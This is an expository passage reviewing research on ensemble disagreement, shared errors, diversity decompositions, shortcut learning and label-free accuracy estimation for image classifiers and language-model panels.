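If confidence is unreliable, a developer might look instead at how much several models disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement measures only the judge-specific parts. Suppose an essay deserves a score of 5. If three judges all give it 8, they agree completely, but their average is 3 points too high. Scores of 3, 5 and 7 would show considerable disagreement, even though their average is exactly right. Without an outside reference or further assumptions, the developer cannot detect the shared error from the scores alone.

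In the example with 100 cues, the cues also appear to agree more when the correlation rises to 0.2, because their variance around their own average falls from 1 to 0.8. This variance is unrelated to whether the vote is right on a particular input.

Disagreement could still be a useful warning if shared errors usually came with unshared ones. Many researchers expected this of neural networks. They reasoned that training networks on the same data makes them give similar answers on that data but does not make them agree on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement should rise after a shift.

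### Does disagreement rise after a shift?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this idea by separating disagreement from the uncertainty of individual models. They measure the uncertainty of a set of probabilities as

U = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

where p_c is the probability of class c. U is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities, the following holds exactly:

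uncertainty of the ensemble = disagreement + average uncertainty of its members

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose one model gives 90% to "cow" and 10% to "camel", and another gives the reverse. Each model has an uncertainty of 0.18, and their disagreement is 0.32. Their averaged prediction gives 50% to each animal and has an uncertainty of 0.5. Two models that both give 50% to each animal also have an ensemble uncertainty of 0.5, but their disagreement is 0.

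Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five networks of the same design that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The shifted data included newly collected test sets, images from another source, and images with artificial fog or blur. As expected, the networks disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones.

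But this difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Any remaining difference was only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both. The networks disagreed more under the shift because it made each of them uncertain about more images. Their disagreement therefore gave little warning of a shift beyond what their individual uncertainty gave.

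This result does not follow from the equation alone, because confident networks can disagree strongly, as the two models in the cow and camel example do. When five networks were all confident about a shifted image, they disagreed about as much as they would have on a familiar image, where confident answers are usually right. If they had disagreed more on shifted images, their disagreement would have helped to expose errors made with high confidence.

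The same variance, which is the members' disagreement, also measures how much averaging helps. The Brier score is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Averaging the members' probabilities gives a Brier score that is lower than the members' average score by exactly the amount of their disagreement. That amount can be very different from how wrong the average is. If all five networks give 99% to the same wrong answer, the disagreement is zero and averaging gains nothing.

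Ensembling and making a single network larger helped on many of the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single larger network that had nearly the same overall Brier score. The image-by-image gains from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data.

They also tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy after a shift than single networks do. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data well, and ensembles followed the same pattern. They were more accurate than their members after a shift, but only by about as much as their higher accuracy on familiar data predicted. Ensembles that mixed different network designs had no extra advantage.

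These results come from large networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly. Abe and colleagues suspect that this capacity explains the results, and warn that ensembles of simpler learners, such as decision trees, may behave differently. The experiments therefore do not establish whether disagreement between the weak heuristics inside a network would be equally uninformative.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

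Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found similar limits with images outside the classes a model was trained on. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used several measures to separate images of those classes from other images. For each measure, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of the images from the training classes and counted how many of the other images it also accepted.

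On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, a threshold on the networks' disagreement accepted 90% of the unfamiliar images. A threshold on a single network's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability across classes, accepted 59%, and one on the five networks' average entropy accepted 52%. Disagreement did badly because the networks were mostly unsure about these images, and networks that all spread their probability over many classes can't disagree much.

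Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because an existing network was confident about them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the five networks were also individually confident on these images but favoured different answers. Disagreement can therefore expose confident errors if the models do not share them.

Networks can differ on unfamiliar data in ways that their disagreement doesn't reflect. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared five networks of similar accuracy, trained from different random seeds. With one detection method, the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected ranged from 47% to 85% across the networks. Averaging the networks' outputs before applying a detection method made detection better and more stable.

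Xia and Bouganis likewise got their best results by averaging a warning score from each network. The score, called energy, depends on the overall size of the network's outputs before softmax. Across the unfamiliar datasets, this method let through an average of 43% of the images, compared with 79% for disagreement. An ensemble can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well even when disagreement between its members is a poor warning sign.

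In simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), where people could review only a fixed number of cases, choosing the cases by disagreement also found fewer of the classifier's errors than choosing them by entropy. The simulated models did not have the systematic shared errors that real ensembles can have.

### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement as a warning sign on a robot task where the world can change without making the input look unusual. A simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three separately trained networks predict what the camera will show next. In familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement was a fairly good guide to their error one step ahead (rank correlation 0.56).

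The researchers then made the floor slippery, so the block kept sliding after a push. The error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm that went off on 5% of ordinary runs went off on only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

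The networks received enough images to show how the block had responded to earlier pushes, but they did not use this information when predicting. All three kept predicting as if the floor were normal. The gap between a prediction and the next camera image gave a better warning, because it roughly doubled on the slippery floor. Measuring that gap requires a reference outside the networks, the actual image, which the robot gets only after it has moved.

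The ensemble was small, and its members had much less training than the published model they were based on. The researchers repeated their test on the published model to see what does not affect its predictions. They got the same result, so the shorter training does not seem to explain it.

### Agreement between language models

Developers often treat a language model's answer as more reliable if the model gives it repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed many sets of 50 answers to the same question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. In 77% of the sets, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those sets that answer was wrong.

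The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent. When it reached 80% agreement, it was wrong 36% of the time. In a separate comparison, asking the smaller model to reason step by step lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems. But repeated answers all come from one set of parameters, so a misconception in the model can affect all of them.

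A different model can catch some of these errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored a model's answers by running a second model over each one once. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this score predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model gave an answer consistently, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong.

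These findings are compatible with the results on image ensembles, whose members usually had the same design and training data. A second language model may have learned something that the first did not, but comparing the two gives no warning when both make the same mistake. As in Kohli's panel, unanimous models can be wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

The models' internal activations may reveal some errors that their agreement hides. Gorbett and colleagues built a detector that uses these activations to find claims on which two models agree but are wrong. Given a random shared error and a random correct agreement, the detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was present in each model's own activations and did not depend on combining the two. On kinds of claim that the detector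 had not been trained on, the more reliable of two versions reached only 68%, and in the worst cases the detector usually ranked the correct agreement as more suspicious.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement can be more useful for estimating a model's overall accuracy than for finding individual errors. Suppose that 80% of the networks produced by a training procedure classify each image in some group as a cow, and 20% classify it as a camel. If these shares are calibrated, 80% of the images show cows and 20% show camels. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability, so their rate of agreement gives the accuracy without any labels.

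A shared error breaks the calibration this method depends on. If every network labels brown cows on sand as camels, the networks agree on all of those images but get every one wrong.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed a method that does not assume calibration. They compared hundreds of networks on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, the networks' accuracies before and after the shift fell close to a straight line when the researchers converted them with Φ⁻¹, the function used earlier for the Gaussian error floor:

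Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Agreement rates between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line, so a developer can estimate a and b from agreement on unlabelled data and use them to predict accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network that is right on 90% of ordinary images, this line predicts 81% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

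The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, of three ways to estimate accuracy. R² measures how closely the agreement rates fit a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | Agreement line | Raw agreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 test images | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
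| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

The method worked well where the agreement rates formed a line, and much less well on the tissue and wildlife images, where they did not. Developers can check for a line without labels, so they often have some warning that the estimate may be poor. But the matching lines are an empirical pattern, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that it holds for every shift.

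Suppose a shift makes every network give the same wrong answer on 30% of inputs and changes nothing on the rest. Two networks that agreed on 90% of familiar inputs now agree on 93%, because they always agree on the affected ones. A network that was right 90% of the time is now right only 63% of the time. For pairs of networks that originally agreed on 80% to 95% of inputs, a plot of agreement after the shift against agreement before it would still form an almost perfect line. The check would therefore detect no problem, and the method would predict that accuracy had risen to about 93%.

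Agreement can still help rank models or datasets when accuracy estimates based on it are wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that, on two shifted datasets where the calibration assumption clearly failed, rankings based on agreement had correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 with rankings based on true performance. But a ranking does not show whether even the best model is accurate enough to use.

To detect harmful shifts, a developer can train a second model, called a "critic", to disagree with the deployed model as much as possible on new, unlabelled data while still agreeing with it on familiar data. This method, called Detectron, flags a shift as harmful if the critic can disagree much more than it could on another familiar sample. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves Detectron. In tests on heart-disease records, the improved version detected shifts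 better than the original with samples of 10, 20 and 50 patients.

A critic could expose a weakness that every member of an ordinary ensemble shares. If all the members identify cows by grass, they will agree about a cow on a beach. A critic could learn to use the animal's shape instead, which gives the same answers as grass does on the training photographs but a different one on the beach. This disagreement would show that the training data support more than one rule, but someone would still have to label some of the new photographs to find out which rule is right.

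## Does making the voters more diverse prevent shared failure?

Developers who can train a critic to disagree with a deployed model can also build an ensemble from models that use different cues. The model of broken links suggests that this helps when the cues fail separately, but not when one event makes them all favor the same wrong answer.

### Splitting the error of an average

Suppose several models estimate a number y. Model i predicts q_i, and q̄ is the average prediction. Each model's error has two parts:

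q_i − y = (q_i − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the models. The cross term is 2(q̄ − y) times the average of q_i − q̄, which is zero, so

(q̄ − y)² = average of (q_i − y)² − average of (q_i − q̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result in 1994. The earlier result about Brier scores is the same identity applied to probabilities.

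The identity seems to suggest that more spread is always better, but increasing the spread can also increase the members' errors. Suppose the true value is 10:

| Predictions | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 14 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 10, 13, 16 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 7, 10, 13 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The second group has nine times the spread of the first, but both groups' averages are 3 too high. The third group has the same spread as the second, but its errors cancel.

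### Why more diversity is not always better

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to models whose predictions vary from one training run to the next:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make. Bias is the error of a training method's typical prediction, variance measures how much the prediction changes between runs, and diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions. The same decomposition holds for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, if the ensemble averages its members' scores before applying softmax.

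If the members differ only through chance events in training, the ensemble has the same bias as one member, and its diversity cannot exceed the average variance. Averaging therefore cannot remove an error that the training method makes on every run, but combining different methods can. Suppose the truth is 10. If one method typically predicts 13 and another 7, each has a squared bias of 9, but their average has none. If they typically predict 13 and 14, combining them lowers the squared bias only from an average of 12.5 to 12.25.

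Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should balance diversity against bias and variance instead of maximising it. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden neurons were much more diverse than networks with 100. The larger networks still made the better ensemble, because their lower bias and variance outweighed the difference in diversity.

Whether disagreement helps a majority vote depends on the right answer. Suppose three of five models label an animal "cow" and two label it "camel". If it is a cow, the models' average error is 40% and the vote's error is 0%. If it is a camel, the models' average error is 60% and the vote's error is 100%. The same disagreement lowers the error by 40 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 40 in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that no rule for combining labels avoids this dependence.

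### Disagreement relative to error

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical test of whether voting is worthwhile. The test uses the disagreement-error ratio, which is the probability that two randomly chosen members disagree, divided by the members' average error rate. This ratio limits the share of the average error that voting can remove.

The share of errors that voting can remove is at most the rate at which two members disagree divided by the members' error rate. If the members are wrong on 10% of inputs and two of them disagree on 5%, voting can remove at most half of the errors. This is because voting can correct a member only where that member disagrees with the winning answer, and a member disagrees with the winning answer no more often than with another randomly chosen member.

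A lower limit holds if the ensemble meets a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence, which describes the whole group rather than a single voter. The condition compares inputs by the share of members that get them wrong. For every t between 0 and ½, inputs where this share is at least t but below ½ must be at least as common as inputs where it is between ½ and 1 − t. With t = 0.3, for example, inputs that at least 30% but fewer than 50% of members get wrong must be at least as common as inputs that 50–70% get wrong. This is close to the condition that Eckhardt and Lee used for separately written programs.

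An ensemble that meets the condition is at least as accurate as its average member. With two possible answers, the share of errors that voting removes is at least the ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 1.5 guarantees that voting removes at least half of them. With ten answers, the guaranteed share is (1.8 × ratio) − 2.6, which is above zero only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

The condition held on every task Theisen and colleagues examined, but it does not rule out shared failure. Networks that are all wrong on the same 30% of inputs and right on the rest meet the condition, but their ratio is zero.

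In six of eight experimental settings, the ratio correlated with the actual gain at 0.96 or higher. Networks with enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly tended to have low ratios and gain little. For 25 copies of BERT, each trained further on seven language tasks, the ratio was below 1 on every task. Random forests, which are votes among decision trees, kept their gains even when the trees fitted the training data perfectly. A tree stops growing once it makes no training errors, whereas a network can have far more capacity than it needs to do the same.

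### Thirty-two colours or one

Lin and colleagues tested their theory of diverse spurious features on the MultiColorMNIST dataset. Each image contains a handwritten digit and 32 colour patches. In training, every patch has the colour that goes with the digit. After the shift, with probability p, each patch instead takes one of ten colours at random. In a second dataset, all 32 patches show the same colour, so they amount to one spurious feature.

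The table gives accuracy after the shift for networks that differ only in their starting weights:

| Networks averaged | 32 colours, p = 0.7 | 32 colours, p = 0.8 | 32 colours, p = 0.9 | One colour, p = 0.7 | One colour, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

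With 32 colours, averaging helps at every strength of shift, although doubling the ensemble from eight to sixteen networks added only about one percentage point. With one colour, averaging does not help at all, apparently because none of the networks uses the digit. Their accuracy almost exactly matches that of a classifier that uses only the colour, which would be right with probability 1 − p + p/10, or 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9.

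Even with 32 colours, an ensemble of sixteen networks was right only about a third of the time at p = 0.9. The digit's shape still identified the class, so the ensemble must have made little use of it.

Adding a different model can also make an ensemble worse. In the earlier model of broken links, accuracy rises with the ratio ((1 − p)n_s + n_v)/√n_s. At p = 0.9, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features has a ratio of 1.57. If a second model adds 20 new spurious features but no invariant ones, the ratio for the average of the two falls to 1.42. If it also adds one new invariant feature, the ratio is about 1.58, and with five it is 2.21.

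### Right when both members are wrong

In the earlier example of the brown dog on grass, two models were wrong but their average was right. Lin and colleagues looked for this pattern in WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. They sorted the images in ImageNet and five shifted datasets by which of the three models classified them correctly.

The averaged model was right on many images that both of the others got wrong, especially in the shifted datasets. Some of these could be luck, since averaging parameters changes a network's behaviour unpredictably. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the number of images on which both models were right and the average was wrong, about 0.5% of each dataset, and still found a substantial gain.

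On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, this gain was larger than the averaged model's overall lead of 1.1 percentage points over the better of the two models. The averaged model lost some of the gain on images that only one model got right, because the fine-tuned copy was overconfident and often outweighed the other model even when wrong.

These corrections affect how we should read studies of language-model panels. If every model in a panel misses a question, a vote among their answers must miss it too. But averaging the scores they give each answer can still pick the right one if it is a strong second choice for most of the models and their first choices differ.

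The two models can share some features and still do better when combined. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, each model used 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the invariant features and 1 of the spurious ones. Each model alone was right about 94% of the time. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 98.9%, and averaging their parameters raised it to 99.9%. Parameter averaging gives shared features extra weight, which helps when most of the shared features are invariant.

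### How strong the shortcut is

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied how easily networks could learn a shortcut. Each image shows the black silhouette of a digit on a photograph, and in training each digit has its own set of photographs. With a few photographs per digit, a network can memorise which photograph goes with which digit. With many, learning the shapes is easier than memorising the photographs. The test images use the same photographs but assign them to the wrong digits.

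With eight photographs per digit, one small network was right 71.3% of the time and an ensemble of eight was right 88.4% of the time, a gain of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 27). The share of answers that matched the photograph instead of the digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four photographs per digit, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network was already right over 91% of the time, so there was little left to gain.

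Hidayat also tested the networks on photographs outside their training data. With four photographs per digit, the ensemble raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6%, a much larger gain than on the reassigned photographs. This is probably because networks that have memorised a photograph all vote for the same wrong digit, whereas they have no shared answer for a new one. However, the new photographs also differ in other ways, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

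The results depend heavily on how the networks learn. Hidayat trained the main ensembles to minimise squared error. With cross-entropy instead, the largest gain from eight networks was 5.3 points. In another comparison, with 16 photographs per digit, one larger network was 25 points more accurate than two smaller ones with nearly the same total parameter count. This is a student project on artificial images, but its main pattern agrees with Lin and colleagues' results.

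### Forcing models to use different cues

Random starting weights often do not make networks different enough, so researchers have tried to force them to differ. Morwani and colleagues trained a small network on image features from a pre-trained ResNet-50. They then found the few directions in the feature space that determined the network's predictions, removed those directions from the data, and trained a second network on what was left.

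On Waterbirds, the first network relied on a space of only three dimensions out of 2,048. The second was almost as accurate without using that space (89.9% compared with 90.3%), so the first network had ignored useful information.

Morwani and colleagues compared the networks' mistakes by taking the network with fewer errors and measuring the share of its errors that the other network avoided. On Waterbirds, this share was 2.9% for two independently trained networks and 14.5% for a network and its forced successor, which still had over 85% of those errors in common. On ImageNet, the share rose from 7.0% to 12.3%. Ensembles with a forced successor also withstood random noise better than ordinary ones, but random noise is a much milder test than a change of background that misleads both networks.

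In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks at once and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. A network's input gradient gives the rate at which its score changes with each pixel. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' input gradients, which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions.

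This penalty alone does not work well, because an image has so many pixels that the networks can keep the penalty low by each responding to a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on gradients that do not resemble natural variation between images. They estimated this variation from unlabelled examples.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label. In each of four tests, only one of them did. With standard training, even the best of eight networks was no better than chance unless the handwritten digit was the picture that matched. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test, averaged over the four tests:

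| Training method, eight networks each | Average of the best accuracies |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.5% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 63.0% |
| Both penalties | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 84.8% |
| Training on data from the test itself | 85.5% |

These figures assume that someone can pick the best network for each test. Combining the networks by ordinary ensembling failed completely. Even with four ideal voters, each using one of the pictures, an equal vote would be right only 69% of the time, because one voter would always be right and the other three would be guessing.

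Choosing a network was also difficult with real medical images. On tissue images from new hospitals, a standard classifier was right 68.4% of the time, and the best of 12 diverse classifiers was right 82.5%. The gain came from putting a new final classifier on top of an existing network, so the network already contained useful features that standard training had neglected. But the penalties produced some classifiers that were worse than the standard one, and the best classifier for one group of hospitals was usually not the best for another. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals were enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly.

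In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) choose the cues in advance. They convert a photograph into several simpler images, such as an outline of its edges, a greyscale version and a blurred version. A separate network makes a prediction from each image, such as the distance to each surface. A change in brightness may ruin one of these predictions but barely affect the one based on edges.

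The method then weights each prediction by the inverse of its estimated variance. If the estimated standard deviation is 1 for one network's prediction and 3 for another's, their weights are 1 and 1/9, so the first gets 90% of the total weight. One reliable network can therefore outweigh several bad ones, unlike in an equal vote.

This works only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable. Networks are often overconfident after a shift, so Yeo and colleagues trained theirs further on distorted images to give higher uncertainty when their errors were larger. They found that these estimates were also useful for kinds of distortion not included in this training, and that the method was considerably more robust than ordinary ensembles. The method also needs at least one cue to remain usable in each part of the image. All the networks use the same photograph, so none of them can use information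 that the camera did not record.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A developer might try to remove a bad cue instead of adding new ones. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that this often makes a model rely more on other shortcuts.

The UrbanCars dataset tests whether models can tell city cars from country cars. Each image also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, which models can use as shortcuts. In training, each shortcut matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of images, and neither does in only 0.25%. Many existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts made models depend less on one of the two but more on the other.

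The vote model suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the car itself contributes 2.5 to the margin, and the background and the object each contribute 2.9 when they match the car and −2.9 when they do not. If only the object is misleading, the margin is 2.5 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.5, and the answer is right. The background is also a shortcut, but here its vote cancels the object's. Without it, the margin is 2.5 − 2.9 = −0.4, and the answer is wrong.

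Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that very different models share. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it misclassified many of the images as cartons. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. Some models lost much less, but all lost some accuracy, including versions of CLIP trained on up to two billion images from the web. Photographs of cartons in CLIP's training data often have watermarks too, so mixing architectures or adding more web data does not guarantee that the models' votes will be independent.

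Li and colleagues propose an ensemble of final layers trained on images with different shortcuts altered, and report that it reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once. But the developer has to know what kinds of shortcut to alter, so the method doesn't directly protect against one that nobody has noticed.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

An adversary can choose a change that affects all the members together. Diversity makes this attack harder but does not prevent it in a simple model where each member's score changes in proportion to small changes in the input and all the members' gradients have the same length. If the gradients point the same way, the average is as easy to attack as one member. If K members have gradients at right angles to each other, the gradient of their average is shorter than one member's by a factor of √K, so the adversary needs a change √K times as large to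 overcome the same margin. Sixteen such members would quadruple the required change.

He et al. (2017) combined several weak defences and found that an adversary who took the whole combination into account could still defeat it with small changes to the input. Later defences trained the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, and some looked strong at first. But when other researchers re-tested defences of this kind with attacks designed for them, much of the apparent protection disappeared. An ensemble's resistance to attacks made for a single network is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an adversary who can attack the average directly.

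### How many voters need a working cue?

Suppose 100 voters of equal weight choose between two answers after a shift. Some of them use a cue that survived and are always right. The cues of the others have broken, and the accuracy of the vote depends on what those voters do:

| Voters with a working cue | The others guess separately | The others all repeat one guess | The others all choose the wrong answer |
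|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the broken cues fail separately, 20 good voters out of 100 are enough, because the guesses of the other 80 mostly cancel, but when the broken cues fail together, the good voters need a majority. Diversity therefore helps when the voters' cues break separately and some voters use cues that still work after the shift. Most training methods for diversity make separate failures more likely, but they can produce voters with working cues only if the training data contain such a cue and some model learns to use it.
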